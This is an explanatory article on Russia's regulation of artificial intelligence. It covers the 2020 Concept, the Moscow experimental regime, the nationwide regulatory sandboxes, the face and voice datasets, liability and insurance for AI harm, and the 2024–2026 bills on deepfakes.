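# Russia's AI law: the experimental legal regimes, the 2020 Concept and the 2026 framework law

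## The 2020 Concept and the Moscow experiment

Russia began to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in 2020 by loosening rules. In April, parliament passed Federal Law No. 123-FZ, which allowed companies in Moscow to develop and use AI under special conditions for five years. Russian lawyers call this kind of arrangement an experimental legal regime, though the more common international name is a regulatory sandbox. For a limited time, named participants test a technology under special rules that replace specified general ones. In August 2020, the federal government approved the Concept, a policy document on how the country should regulate AI and robotics until 2024. Law No. 258-FZ extended experimental legal regimes to the whole country from 2021, and in July 2026 Russia adopted a law on large AI models, No. 243-FZ.

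### How Russia makes its rules on AI

A federal law starts as a bill in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, which votes on it in three readings. The bill then goes to the Federation Council, the upper house, which represents the regions, and then to the president for signature. The last steps can be quick. The Duma passed the nationwide sandbox law on 22 July 2020, the Federation Council approved it on 24 July and the president signed it on 31 July (*Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации*, 2020).

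Many Russian statutes on technology are framework laws, which set out definitions, principles and powers and leave the detail to rules that the government or a ministry issues without a vote in parliament. The government acts mainly through resolutions, which can lay down general rules, and orders, which mostly direct officials. The Concept is an order, No. 2129-r, and put no duty on companies. It instructed ministries and Roscosmos, the state space corporation, to follow it when drafting policy and regulation and to send proposals to the Economy Ministry within three months.

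Several state bodies have overlapping roles in AI policy. The Economy Ministry collected the proposals in 2020. The Digital Development Ministry runs the state's data systems, and the law of July 2026 made it the authorised body for AI, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ*. The Federal Security Service (FSB) has a say in how organisations must anonymise personal data. In June 2025 the government set up a Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko to coordinate the introduction of AI in public administration and the economy, according to www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* (2025). The 2020 Concept had already called for a way to settle overlapping powers and suggested making AI policy a separate function of the state.

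The policy behind Russia's AI law dates from 10 October 2019, when President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 490, which adopted a national AI strategy running to 2030. The decree, translated by CSET as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), required a federal project named "Artificial Intelligence", a yearly progress report to the president and money in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy also outlined the main directions for a future system of AI regulation, and the 2020 Concept was meant to turn that outline into a programme for lawmakers.

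### The Concept of August 2020

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told a government meeting that the Concept would help "remove barriers in various spheres, from medicine to space", according to ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020). The full text, the Russian government's *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), lists ten principles in order, starting with stimulation as the basis of regulation. The second is that lawmakers should adopt restrictions if AI carries an objectively high risk of harm to people, their rights or the interests of society and the state, not merely because someone uses AI.

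The remaining principles include self-regulation through ethics codes, equal access for small firms to sandboxes and state data, and technological sovereignty, meaning sufficient independence from foreign technology. Five ethical norms accompany them. Four are that human welfare takes priority over other aims, AI systems should not harm people on their own initiative, developers should design systems to comply with the law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate behaviour unlawfully. The fifth, human control, applies only as far as the system's required autonomy allows. This qualification weakens the norm considerably, because autonomy makes control difficult.

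The government acknowledged that views differed widely on the right balance between citizens, companies and the state, and it left the most disputed points open. It listed legal obstacles, and much of the list concerned data. Russian information law was mainly about keeping information confidential, and developers had few lawful ways to get the records they needed. The government wanted looser rules for anonymised data, which is personal data processed so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. It also wanted public bodies to open more of their data, and proposed to examine whether hospitals, banks and others bound by professional secrecy could hand records to outside processors.

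The 2020 Concept said that the technology of the time did not call for radical changes to liability rules, but that the question of who is liable when a highly autonomous system causes harm still had to be settled. It named no-fault liability, insurance and compensation funds as candidates. Without specific rules, insurers could not cover AI systems at all or could do so only at unreasonable prices, and the lack of cover discouraged deployment. The government thought insurance rules would have to wait for technical standards and for a way to collect the statistics insurers use to calculate premiums. But loss statistics come from systems already in use, so delaying the rules risked delaying the deployment that would produce the statistics.

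The Concept left two questions about intellectual property unanswered. The first was whether Russian law should begin to protect works that an AI system produced without a human creative contribution, and who would own them if it did. The second was on what terms developers could train systems on other people's works. The Concept did set an order for technical standards and certification. Robotics already had a set of standards but AI had hardly any, so standards should come before certification. Certification should normally be voluntary, and compulsory only in exceptional cases where the standard it enforces already exists.

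The Concept then covered eight fields: health care, public administration, transport, construction, smart cities, finance, space and industry. It was most specific about health care and transport. Developers of medical software could not be sure whether a diagnostic program or a chatbot counted as a medical device that needed state registration, and registration took too long for products that change with every update. Hospitals lacked clear legal grounds for passing anonymised records to developers. Russia also had no procedure for admitting vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, at which a car needs no human driver in some or all conditions. The government wanted rules that would let test engineers sit in the passenger seat or supervise remotely, and eventually rules for permanent use outside an experiment.

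Some of these proposals are hard to reconcile with the promise of human control. In the chapter on smart cities, the government listed obstacles to video surveillance with biometric identification among the barriers to remove. It also suggested that people could set goals and supervise instead of taking part in individual actions. The government was more cautious in the chapter on public administration, where it said that agencies should start with uses that involve no critical decisions and that there should be a way to review decisions made with the help of AI.

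### What the government had delivered by 2024

The Concept ended with a list of areas in which Russia was to adopt legislation by 2024, and the results were mixed. A simplified route to testing was the easiest promise to keep, because the president had signed the nationwide sandbox law nineteen days before the government approved the Concept. Self-regulation also advanced when large Russian technology companies signed an AI ethics code in October 2021.

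New rules on liability, insurance and intellectual property applied only inside the sandboxes. Law No. 169-FZ of July 2024 requires each sandbox's programme to include terms on liability insurance and on the use of intellectual property created during the test, according to an official notice, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*. The same reform set up a commission to investigate harm caused by AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes* (2024).

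The main reform of data law came in August 2024, but the datasets it provided for were not due until September 2025, after the period the Concept covered. The plan for international work fared worse. The government had said Russia should help write the rules at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but Russia's membership of the Council of Europe ended in March 2022.

It is unclear whether the government approved a second concept to replace the first. The gap had less effect than the lapse of a statute would have, because the Concept bound only officials and the end of its planning period in 2024 did not cause any rule to stop applying.

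### Law 123-FZ: who could take part, and on what terms

The Moscow experiment came before the Concept. Duma First Deputy Speaker Alexander Zhukov and Irina Belykh, a member of the Duma's committee on legislation, wrote the bill, which appeared in the Duma's database on 7 February 2020, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). It became law eleven weeks later, on 24 April. The text changed very little before it passed, according to Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* (2020).

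The Moscow law's definition of AI has outlasted much of the rest of the law. In the translation in Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020), AI is a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and reaching decisions without a predefined algorithm, while "producing results at least comparable with results of a human's intellectual activity". Clifford Chance's *Russia's New Law Encourages Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies in Moscow* (2020) lists computer vision, natural language processing, and speech recognition and synthesis among the technologies covered.

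The weakness of Moscow's definition is its comparison with people. Read literally, it excludes a system that performs clearly worse than a person, though such a system may be the most likely to cause harm. Four months later, the government advised in the Concept against a single definition for all sectors because each might need its own. Legislators later departed from that advice. The 2026 law uses a definition very close to Moscow's but adds a reference to results that surpass those of humans, as the Moskva agency reported.

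The special rules applied only to companies and individual entrepreneurs on the city's register of participants. Those registered in Moscow and working on AI, or planning to, could apply to the city to join. The Moscow government could set the conditions, requirements and procedures for developing and using AI within the experiment. A coordination council monitored the experiment, and proposals were to go to the federal government at the end, according to AEB's *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*. The purpose was to learn how AI technologies work and which parts of the economy need them, and then to decide whether to amend legislation, according to Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*.

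A company could learn rather little from the statute alone about what it could now do. Before the experiment started, Maxim Ali, a partner at the law firm Maxima Legal, called it a framework law. He expected later acts to supply a significant part of the rules, including those on specific technologies (Maxima Legal, *Maxim Ali has commented on an experimental law for artificial intelligence*). The city did adopt a regulation to implement the regime, which is the subject of the study *Экспериментальное правовое регулирование в сфере искусственного интеллекта в России*. Gowling WLG traced the wider sandbox law to the problems that the Moscow law had raised.

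The clearest gain for participants was permission to process anonymised personal data without consent. Under the personal data act, Law No. 152-FZ of 2006, an organisation normally needs a person's consent, or another ground listed in statute, to process their data. Law 123-FZ amended Article 6 of the act to add a ground for anonymised data used for the purposes of the experiment. It also amended Article 10 to do something similar within the stricter rules for sensitive categories such as health. In return, participants could not pass the data to anyone outside the experiment. How well this protects privacy depends heavily on the quality of the anonymisation, because data that counts as anonymised under Russian law may still identify a person when combined with other information.

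### What the experiment produced

Moscow had more than 130 AI projects in late November 2026, in fields from construction and transport to medicine and culture, according to *Искусственный интеллект в Москве* (2026) in the parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. AI services analyse CT scans and help doctors prepare reports, but the doctor makes the final medical decision. Traffic software assesses road conditions, and an officer decides whether to close a road. The city also had six experimental legal regimes in operation, mostly for driverless transport, and a regime for delivery robots was added in early October.

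None of these figures measures the effect of Law 123-FZ. The count of 130 projects covers the whole city, and many of them may have needed no special rules. The regimes for driverless transport belong to the nationwide sandbox system. There seems to be no published count of participants in the Moscow experiment, or evaluation of which general rules they tested and which ones hindered them. Because the experiment's stated purpose was to inform legislation, it needed such an evaluation more than a large number of projects.

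Some indirect evidence suggests that the experiment fed little back into federal law. More than a year after the experiment's original end date, at the round table that Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported, the chair of Moscow's city parliament, Alexei Shaposhnikov, proposed that a commission of federal and regional legislators examine the experience of Moscow and other regions with AI and sandboxes. That work might lead to proposals to amend federal rules. Law 123-FZ had already promised much the same in 2020.

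### Faces and voices: Article 6.1

The most contested part of Law 123-FZ was added four years after the rest, when the president signed Law No. 233-FZ on 8 August 2024. The new law created a national system of anonymised datasets and gave Moscow a version of its own. Denuo's *Russia introduces law on anonymised datasets* (2024) sets out the federal procedure. The Digital Development Ministry requests specific data from an organisation that holds personal data. The organisation must anonymise the data under rules that the government writes with the FSB, then deliver it to a state information system. The ministry assembles the datasets there, leaving out sensitive categories such as health and ethnicity.

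State and municipal bodies get access immediately, and qualifying businesses get it one year after the data arrives. To qualify, companies must be under Russian control, and individuals must have no foreign citizenship and no convictions for computer crimes, among other conditions. Users work with the data inside the system and cannot copy it out.

Law 233-FZ added Article 6.1 to Law 123-FZ, allowing Moscow to build regional datasets. Under part 4 of the article, public bodies and organisations under their control can process and transfer images of faces and recordings of voices without asking for consent. The federal scheme does not treat these data this way. The bodies must notify the person and can proceed if the person does not object, but must destroy the data if the person does. The federal ministry can also use data from Moscow's system, but only after anonymisation.

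The fullest criticism is in Olifirenko (2025), *Правовое регулирование обработки и использования лица и голоса*. Artem Olifirenko, a data protection specialist and master's student in law, argues that faces and voices remain biometric whatever the statute calls them, and that the statutory article replaces consent with a right to refuse. How well that right protects people depends on the notice, because someone who misses or does not understand the message ends up in the dataset without having agreed.

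His more original objection is that Russia's rules do little to control a model after it is trained. The draft anonymisation rules that the government prepared in 2025 are strict about the data. Organisations may use only approved methods, must store identifying and anonymised data separately, and must make it impossible to restore the original. But an AI model trained on the anonymised data may still pick up individual traits, such as patterns of speech, that let someone work out who a person is. Olifirenko found no duty to test a finished model for this, no category in Russian law for models that can reconstruct an identity, and no certification of the computers used for training. The law prohibits harmful uses of the datasets and the transfer of results to foreigners, but it does not limit the purposes for which someone may train a model, so a developer could later adapt one for commercial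 profiling.

He wants the Digital Development Ministry to close these gaps by order, with a classification of models by risk, compulsory tests before and after release, a list of permitted training purposes and accredited computing environments. His case rests on legal analysis rather than a demonstrated attack, and it would take testing to find out whether anyone could in practice recover a person's identity from a model trained under these conditions. The concern is still reasonable for this kind of data, because a face is itself an identifier, and removing the identity from an image tends to remove much of what makes it useful for training.

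The official case for Law 233-FZ is more general. Denuo summarises its stated aims as letting business and the state exchange anonymised data, training AI models, and reducing the amount of personal data in circulation while making it more secure. Processing data inside a closed state system serves the last aim because fewer copies exist outside it. But none of the aims explains why faces and voices in particular should be processed without consent.

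### Whether the experiment ended

As enacted, Law 123-FZ set the experiment to run from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. It is not clear whether legislators extended it or let it lapse on that date.

The amendments to the personal data act are more likely to still be in force, because they are part of a permanent statute, and Olifirenko, writing in 2025, treated both as current law. Article 6.1 probably also remained in force after the original term ended. The federal dataset system was due to start on 1 September 2025, two months after that term ran out, and legislators would have had little reason to connect it to a Moscow system that was about to disappear. In 2024 they also added the regional datasets to the title of Law 123-FZ, alongside the experiment, which suggests that they saw the two as separate. If the experiment did lapse, Moscow's companies lost the register and its special conditions,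 while the rules on residents' data stayed in force.

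## Sandboxes across Russia from 2021: procedure, results and compensation for harm

Moscow's experiment was a single regime with its own statute. Law 258-FZ instead sets out a procedure for the federal government to create any number of regimes, each with its own participants, territory and list of suspended rules. The law covers more than AI. A government resolution of October 2020 lists ten types of eligible technology, including big data, quantum computing and robotics, according to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025). The law's title originally referred to digital innovations and now also includes technological ones.

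### Which rules a regime can set aside

Law 258-FZ names eight fields: medicine, transport (including drones), farming, financial markets, distance selling, construction, public services and industry. The government can add others. It approves a programme for each regime by resolution. The programme must list the exact provisions that stop applying to participants and their replacements. The Moscow law left most such details to the city.

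A government resolution ranks below a federal law, so a programme cannot override a statute unless that statute expressly allows it. Parliament therefore had to add permissions to existing laws, which it did in July 2021 with Law 331-FZ. Some are broad. Buryaga and colleagues note that AI-assisted health care within a regime is exempt from the requirements on the ethics committee and expert council that a state body sets up. Patients therefore depend more on the programme's risk assessment.

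A programme cannot restrict constitutional rights or cover activities that carry a high risk of damage to the vital interests of people, society or the state. The law's examples are the protection of state secrets and the security of critical information infrastructure. But the law does not define high risk, and driving a heavy truck without a driver on a public motorway arguably qualifies.

### How a company gets a regime

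Companies and individual entrepreneurs can propose a regime, and so can public bodies if the regime concerns public services. An applicant cannot be a foreign company, or a Russian one in which companies from listed offshore jurisdictions hold half or more of the capital. Applicants must not be insolvent or have large tax debts.

The applicant must show that existing rules make its innovation impossible or much harder to introduce. It must also assess the risks, propose ways to limit them and attach a draft of the programme, so the company writes the first version of its own exemptions. This is practical because the company knows best which rules get in its way, but a great deal then depends on how closely officials read the draft.

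The Economy Ministry checks the application and sends it to the ministry responsible for the field, to an organisation that represents business and, if the regime is for a single region, to that region's government. Each replies that the regime is possible, possible with changes, or impossible. If both ministries and the region call it impossible, the application fails. If they all support it, the application goes to the government. If they disagree, a coordinating body tries to settle the dispute and refuses the application if it cannot. The business organisation's reply does not affect which of these routes the application takes. The Bank of Russia decides on applications for financial markets.

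Once a regime is running, participants must tell customers which ordinary rules do not apply, and a customer who goes ahead is treated as having agreed. If the programme allows participants to process anonymised data, they may not pass the data to anyone else and must destroy it when they leave. A participant loses its status after more than two breaches of the programme in a year, or more than one gross breach, and can challenge the decision in court.

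The government can suspend a whole regime for up to three months, for instance if it has had no participants or applications for three months. It can end a regime early if unforeseen risks emerge that the participants cannot remove.

### Driverless trucks on the M-11

Article 20 of the Road Safety Law of 1995 was one legal obstacle to running driverless trucks on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. It requires companies that operate vehicles to keep them in the technical condition set by Russian rules and international treaties, and to keep vehicles with serious faults off the road. Russia still had no procedure for admitting driverless vehicles to the road, so a company had no ordinary way to show that such a truck was roadworthy.

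Since the 2021 amendments, a sandbox programme can adjust the terms defined in the Road Safety Law, which helps when a statute was written for vehicles with human drivers. It can also change or lift the requirements of Article 20 for participants. The Sverdlovsk Regional Court confirmed this in a December 2022 ruling, which Shakhov (2025) cites in *Введение экспериментальных правовых режимов в условиях цифровой трансформации*. The government had approved its regime for the M-11, called the Unmanned Logistical Corridor, in October 2022.

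A programme must replace the rules it lifts with safety measures that bind the participants, name the authority that inspects them and define a gross breach. Those conditions protect the trucking company's customers, who also have much more choice about taking part than other motorists do. The law requires participants to notify outsiders whose interests the experiment may affect, including with notices at the entrances to the territory. But a driver who reads such a notice on a motorway can hardly decline to share the road, so compensation matters more than consent for other motorists.

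Under the original rules, a regime could last at most three years and normally started on the twentieth working day after the resolution, so the M-11 regime would have expired in mid-November 2025. On 13 November 2025, the government approved another regime for highly automated vehicles. The timing suggests that the new regime replaced older ones, although the government could also have extended the M-11 regime under rules that came into force in January 2025. If the new regime was a replacement, three years of testing led to more temporary rules.

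To judge whether permanent rules would have been justified, lawmakers would need the distances driven, the numbers of crashes and of times a person had to take over, and comparable figures for ordinary trucks. This evidence is hard to find. Maria Kovalenko, a legal scholar at Volgograd State University, wrote that as of November 2025 there was no complete information on the progress and results of Russia's experimental regimes (Kovalenko (2025), in *Experimental Legal Regime*).

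### How many regimes, and in what fields

According to Buryaga and colleagues, 16 regimes were under way in spring 2025, 13 of them concerning unmanned vehicles. Later that year, Kovalenko cited an Economy Ministry forecast that put the number introduced so far at 18. That figure may include regimes that had ended, and the ministry may have written its forecast before the government approved two more regimes that autumn. The two articles describe the nine regimes below, which give an idea of the range.

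| Approved | Resolution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | No. 309 | Highly automated vehicles |
| 17 October 2022 | No. 1849 | Driverless freight on the M-11 |
| 9 December 2022 | No. 2276 | Personal medical assistants that collect health data |
| 29 December 2022 | No. 2495 | Transport services with highly automated vehicles in several regions |
| 18 July 2023 | No. 1164 | Telemedicine |
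| 16 September 2023 | No. 1510 | Agricultural drones |
| 2 November 2023 | No. 1840 | "Aerologistics", a regime for unmanned aircraft |
| 31 October 2025 | No. 1706 | Electronic signatures on medical consent forms |
| 13 November 2025 | No. 1790 | Highly automated vehicles |

Transport has by far the most regimes, followed by medicine with three. The telemedicine regime lets doctors adjust a diagnosis or order remote monitoring without seeing the patient in person. Its programme specifies what clinics must tell patients and what their information systems must be able to do, but leaves the clinics to build the technology. The regime for consent forms has little to do with AI, which is a reason not to treat the total number of regimes as a measure of AI testing.

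Surprisingly, the Bank of Russia had not used its power to create regimes in the financial sector, according to Kovalenko. It has run its own sandbox since 2018, where firms test services without involving real customers. That may have reduced the need for a regime under Law 258-FZ, although firms learn less from such tests about how a service works in practice.

Eighteen regimes in almost five years is few, given how quickly legal experiments in general have grown. The number Russia launched each year rose fourteenfold between 2016 and 2023, according to the Agency for Strategic Initiatives (cited in Akhmadova and Shchunina, 2025, *Расширение направлений экспериментальных правовых режимов*). Many experiments fall outside Law 258-FZ. In July 2024, for example, the government issued its own resolution to set up a trial of a national digital platform for freight documents. Such trials are often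 simpler for the state because it designs them itself and does not have to wait for a company to apply.

This growth worries some lawyers. In 2023 the government's Institute of Legislation and Comparative Law warned that wider use of experiments could make the legal order less stable. Akhmadova and Shchunina agree and propose a general federal law with common terms, a standard procedure and a set of indicators for judging results. The indicators would probably help most, because Law 258-FZ already has a detailed procedure, while information on results is still incomplete.

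### From experiment to general law

Law 258-FZ sets out how special rules that were tested successfully can become permanent. Participants in a regime of more than a year report at least 70 working days before it expires. The Economy Ministry then has 30 working days to analyse the results, with a public discussion. Together with the sector ministry and the business organisation, it concludes whether the special rules should become general law, either as they are or with changes. If the conclusion is favourable, the ministry proposes amendments and the government decides whether to pursue them or to extend the regime.

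The original version limited any extension to a year, even if the government had already decided to change the general rules. A company whose experiment had succeeded could therefore lose its permission because parliament took more than a year to pass the amendments. Law 169-FZ of July 2024 eased the problem by allowing an extension of up to three years, combined with a change in the regime's conditions. It also required the government to report to parliament every year on the regimes' progress. The longer extension gives companies more security but makes it easier for officials to put off a decision on permanent rules.

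Three years is too short for some experiments. At Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea, a separate regime under education law lets pupils start a university course in information technology after the ninth year of school instead of the eleventh. The regime runs until July 2033 because the organisers want to see four or five groups of students graduate before they recommend the model to others.

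Shakhov is more concerned about the companies, which invest in a technology without any guarantee that they can keep using it after the regime ends. He proposes insuring their investments, giving them tax breaks, and lifting the limits on time and territory for successful experiments. The tax breaks would require a change in the law, under which a regime cannot be grounds for them. The case for lifting the limits is stronger, but it depends on establishing that the experiment succeeded. The law lets the government provide for a transition period at the end of a regime, which would meet part of his concern if officials used it consistently.

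His example of a successful experiment is the special tax for the self-employed, which began in four regions under a 2018 law and later spread to the whole country. That experiment had its own statute, and Kovalenko disputes that it was an experimental legal regime, since it tested a tax rather than a company's innovation. The tax was also much easier to evaluate than driverless trucks are. A tax authority can count registrations and payments, but a few years of testing may not reveal the main risk of driverless trucks, which is a rare but serious accident.

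### Harm caused by AI

The original law required whoever caused harm during an experiment to compensate the victim under ordinary civil law, even if the participant had acted lawfully. A programme could require participants to carry liability insurance, but did not have to. Law 169-FZ, in force since 5 January 2025, made insurance compulsory and introduced a separate procedure for harm involving AI.

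If an AI system used in a regime kills or injures someone, or damages property, the ministry responsible for the field must set up a commission, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). The Economy Ministry set the details in Order No. 752 of November 2024. The commission examines the nature and extent of the harm, the circumstances that may have caused it and whether measures are needed to prevent a repeat. It records its conclusions on a standard form, and the Economy Ministry can rely on them to suspend the participant.

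The procedure has an obvious weakness because the ministry that sets up the commission also gave an opinion on whether the regime should exist and then monitored it. If the commission found the programme itself unsafe, it would be criticising the ministry's own judgement.

Buryaga and colleagues explain that Law 169-FZ also requires participants to keep a register of intellectual property, including anything created with AI. The law firm Zuykov adds that the amendments provide for records of AI technologies and for access to information about who is responsible for harm the technologies cause. This information could save a victim a good deal of trouble, because several companies may have contributed to a system, and each has a reason to blame the others after an accident.

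The main criticism in Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта*, is that knowing who was involved does not settle who has to pay. Under Article 931 of the Civil Code, a company can insure its own liability or someone else's, such as that of the developer who supplied the AI system. But the policy is only useful if it covers whoever is found liable, and the law does not say clearly enough who that is. A company could pay to insure the developer's liability, only for a court to hold the company itself responsible.

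The two lawyers also object that each programme sets its own insured events, sums and payment procedure. They argue that legislation should set the main terms, because participants cannot opt out of the insurance. Victims have an even stronger interest in this, since their cover may depend on which experiment harmed them. A single sum for every regime would make little sense, because a heavy truck can do far more damage than a delivery robot. A statutory minimum for each type of activity would make victims' cover depend less on the programme and still reflect differences in risk.

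Battakhov and Ovchinnikova would also extend the rules to environmental damage. The current rules cover harm to people and property, but not the damage that activities such as farming with drones could do to water or wildlife that no one privately owns.

### Slow approval and the position of small firms

The original deadlines support the complaint that approval is slow. The stages totalled 85 working days, or about four months: 15 to check the application, 25 to collect opinions, 15 for the Economy Ministry's own conclusion and 30 for the government or the coordinating body. If the coordinating body asked for changes, the applicant had 15 days to make them and the body had another 30 to assess them. Law 169-FZ cut the minimum time from 90 working days to 50, according to Moscow Polytechnic's *Дайджест новостей нормативного правового регулирования рынка Автонет* (2024).

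The shorter deadlines reduce only part of the wait, because they do not cover the time a company needs to draft a programme or the time parliament needs to amend a statute that makes no allowance for sandboxes. The earliest driverless regime in the table came more than a year after the nationwide system began and eight months after Law 331-FZ opened the Road Safety Law to experiments. The small number of regimes could reflect weak demand as well as slow procedure. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how many companies applied, how many applications officials rejected and how long successful applicants waited.

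There is less evidence on whether the system favours large firms. The law provides for equal treatment of applicants and sets no minimum size, and Law 169-FZ dropped an earlier requirement that an applicant's directors have no criminal record. But much of the work is about the same for a small company as for a large one, including drafting the programme, assessing the risks, keeping a register of customers, handling complaints and writing the final report. Compulsory insurance has been a further expense since 2025.

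A small firm can avoid some of this by joining an existing regime, but the government has to amend the programme to admit it unless the programme provides a simpler way. In the regime for medical consent forms, Moscow's health department chooses which clinics take part. This is probably quicker than a government resolution, but it gives the city considerable influence over who benefits.

The order in which companies enter also matters, because the first participants can operate under rules that do not yet apply to their competitors. The Economy Ministry has to keep a public register of the regimes, their participants and applications to join. Breaking that register down by company size, and adding how long each applicant waited, would make both complaints much easier to test.

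## Bills on deepfakes and the rules on liability for harm

Outside the sandboxes, Russia has no special procedure or compulsory insurance for harm caused by AI. Victims rely on the Civil Code and prosecutors on the Criminal Code, as they would for any other harm. Since 2024, members of parliament have tried to change this for deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered recordings or images that convincingly imitate a real person.

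### The ordinary rules

Under Article 1064 of the Civil Code, whoever causes harm must compensate for it in full unless they prove they were not at fault. The victim does not have to prove fault, but must show who caused the harm, how large it was and how the defendant's conduct led to it.

Article 1079 imposes liability without fault for sources of increased danger, such as vehicles, explosives and high-voltage electricity. The owner is liable unless the harm resulted from force majeure or the victim's own intent. The list is not exhaustive, and in 2010 the Supreme Court described such a source as any activity that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. A driverless truck qualifies because it is a vehicle. Highly autonomous software might also fit the description, but only a court could decide that.

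Sellers and manufacturers are also liable without fault, under Article 1095, if a defect in a product or misleading information about it causes injury or damages property. The victim does not have to be the buyer. But the rule applies only to products bought for consumer use, so a company that loses money because of faulty business software has to rely on its contract or on Article 1064.

Article 152.1 requires a person's consent to publish or use their image, except when the use is in the public interest, in most scenes shot in public places, or when the person posed for payment. A 2013 reform added Article 152.2, which restricts the collection and use of information about private life, as Dmitry Golovanov of the Moscow Media Law and Policy Centre explained at the time. Neither article protects the voice as such.

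### A cloned voice and a bank transfer

If someone clones a man's voice from his social media videos, calls the man's mother and persuades her to send 300,000 roubles to a stranger's account, the caller has committed fraud under Article 159 of the Criminal Code and owes her compensation. Article 159 covers theft by deception, whatever the method.

In June 2026 Vladimir Vedernikov, who heads the Justice Ministry's department for forensic policy, said that the person who made a deepfake, the organisers and those who profited should all be liable if they shared a common intent. SecurityLab's *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that investigators can more easily find the person who made the call or received the money than those who prepared the fake and ran the scheme.

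The owner of the receiving account is usually the easiest person to identify, because the bank has the owner's name. The mother can sue the owner for unjust enrichment without proving that they took part in the fraud. But many such owners have lent their card to criminals for a small fee and have little money to repay her.

The mother's own bank is liable in fewer cases. Since July 2024, banks have had to check transfers against a Bank of Russia database of accounts linked to fraud. A bank that sends money to a listed account without first pausing the payment must refund the customer. If the account is not listed, or if she confirms the payment after the pause, she will probably bear the loss.

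A claim against the developer of the cloning program would be harder still. The program had no defect, since it imitated the voice as intended, and nobody lost control of it. Under Article 1064, the mother could argue that the developer should have checked whether the son had agreed to the cloning. But the court might well find that the fraudster's deliberate act caused the loss.

She would also need to know which program the fraudster used. Forensic experts look for clues such as file metadata, traces of compression and inconsistent lighting, according to *Technology of Deepfake* (Stepanov and Basangov, 2026), but an ordinary phone call may leave no recording to examine.

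The son is also a victim, but Article 152.1 does not help him because it protects only images. He could try to rely on the rules for personal data or on the Civil Code's open list of personal rights. Khokhlova (2025), of the Second Cassation Court, notes in *Уголовно-правовые и цивилистические аспекты охраны голоса* that legislation does not regulate voice synthesis.

When an AI system causes harm and no fraudster is involved, it is unclear which company should pay, as it is in the sandboxes. In February 2024 the president added a principle to the national AI strategy that liability should be divided between developers and users according to the nature and extent of the harm (АНО «Цифровая экономика», *Регуляторный дайджест*, 2024). This gives lawmakers a direction, but a court could hardly use it to calculate anyone's share. Law 243-FZ did not settle the question. After the Duma passed it,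 the banking technology expert Roman Mezentsev called for explicit rules on whether the user, the company that deployed a model or its developer pays when false output causes damage (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026).

### Two bills from September 2024

Yaroslav Nilov, a Duma deputy from the nationalist party LDPR, and Senator Alexei Pushkov introduced Bill No. 718538-8 on 16 September 2024. According to Alikhadzhiyeva's *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности* (2025), the bill would increase penalties for offenders who use the image, voice or biometric data of the victim or someone else to commit theft, fraud, computer fraud, extortion or defamation, or to cause property damage by deception.

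The sponsors wrote that the bill covered images and voices, "including" falsified or artificially created ones, so it also covered genuine ones. A blackmailer threatening to publish a real photograph would have faced the same increase in penalty as one who had fabricated the photograph. This wording avoids arguments over whether a recording is synthetic, but it covers much more than deepfakes.

The criminologist Inna Alikhadzhiyeva objects mainly to the choice of offences. The sponsors left out incitement to suicide, interference in elections, falsification of evidence and the distribution of pornography, although deepfakes could make all of these easier. The last omission is especially odd given an estimate she cites from the company Home Security Heroes, that pornography makes up 98% of all deepfakes. She would rather add a single aggravating circumstance to Article 63 of the Criminal Code,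 so that judges could apply it to any crime.

The bill might also have changed few fraud sentences. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison, but the maximum rises to five years for a group and ten for an organised group. Deepfake fraud often involves several people, so prosecutors who can prove the group's role can already seek the longer terms.

Another bill introduced that month would give people like the son in the example a clearer claim. It would protect a person's voice as a personal non-property right, much as the law protects a person's image. Others would need consent to use an AI-generated recording of someone's voice, and recordings published in breach of these rules would be withdrawn from circulation, according to www1.ru's *Protecting a person's voice from AI proposed in Russia* (2024). Breaches would have civil rather than criminal consequences. Senator Artem Sheikin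 supported the change, arguing that current law protects a voice only as part of a work covered by intellectual property rights.

Consent would not be needed if the use served the public interest or if the person was paid to make the original recording. The second exception resembles the rule on paid posing, but it suits voices badly because a client pays a voice actor for particular recordings, while a model trained on them can produce any number of new ones. prog.world's *How to protect your voice?* discusses an example, the case that voice actor Alena Andronova brought against Tinkoff Bank after a 2019 agreement. Under this exception, a bank in that position could argue that it needed no consent because it had paid for the recording.

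There is no sign that either bill had become law by December 2026.

### The proposals of summer 2026

LDPR returned to the subject on 14 July 2026 with Bill No. 1288702-8, this time with the general approach that Alikhadzhiyeva preferred. Deputies led by Leonid Slutsky, with Senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin, proposed adding deepfakes to the aggravating circumstances in Article 63, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026). The new item covers recordings and images that imitate words or actions of a person who never said or did them. It also covers invented people, whom the 2024 bill did not clearly include.

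An aggravating circumstance gives the judge a reason to impose a longer sentence within the existing range, but it does not raise the maximum. An offender who confesses and helps investigators normally cannot receive more than two-thirds of the maximum prison term, but this limit does not apply if there is an aggravating circumstance.

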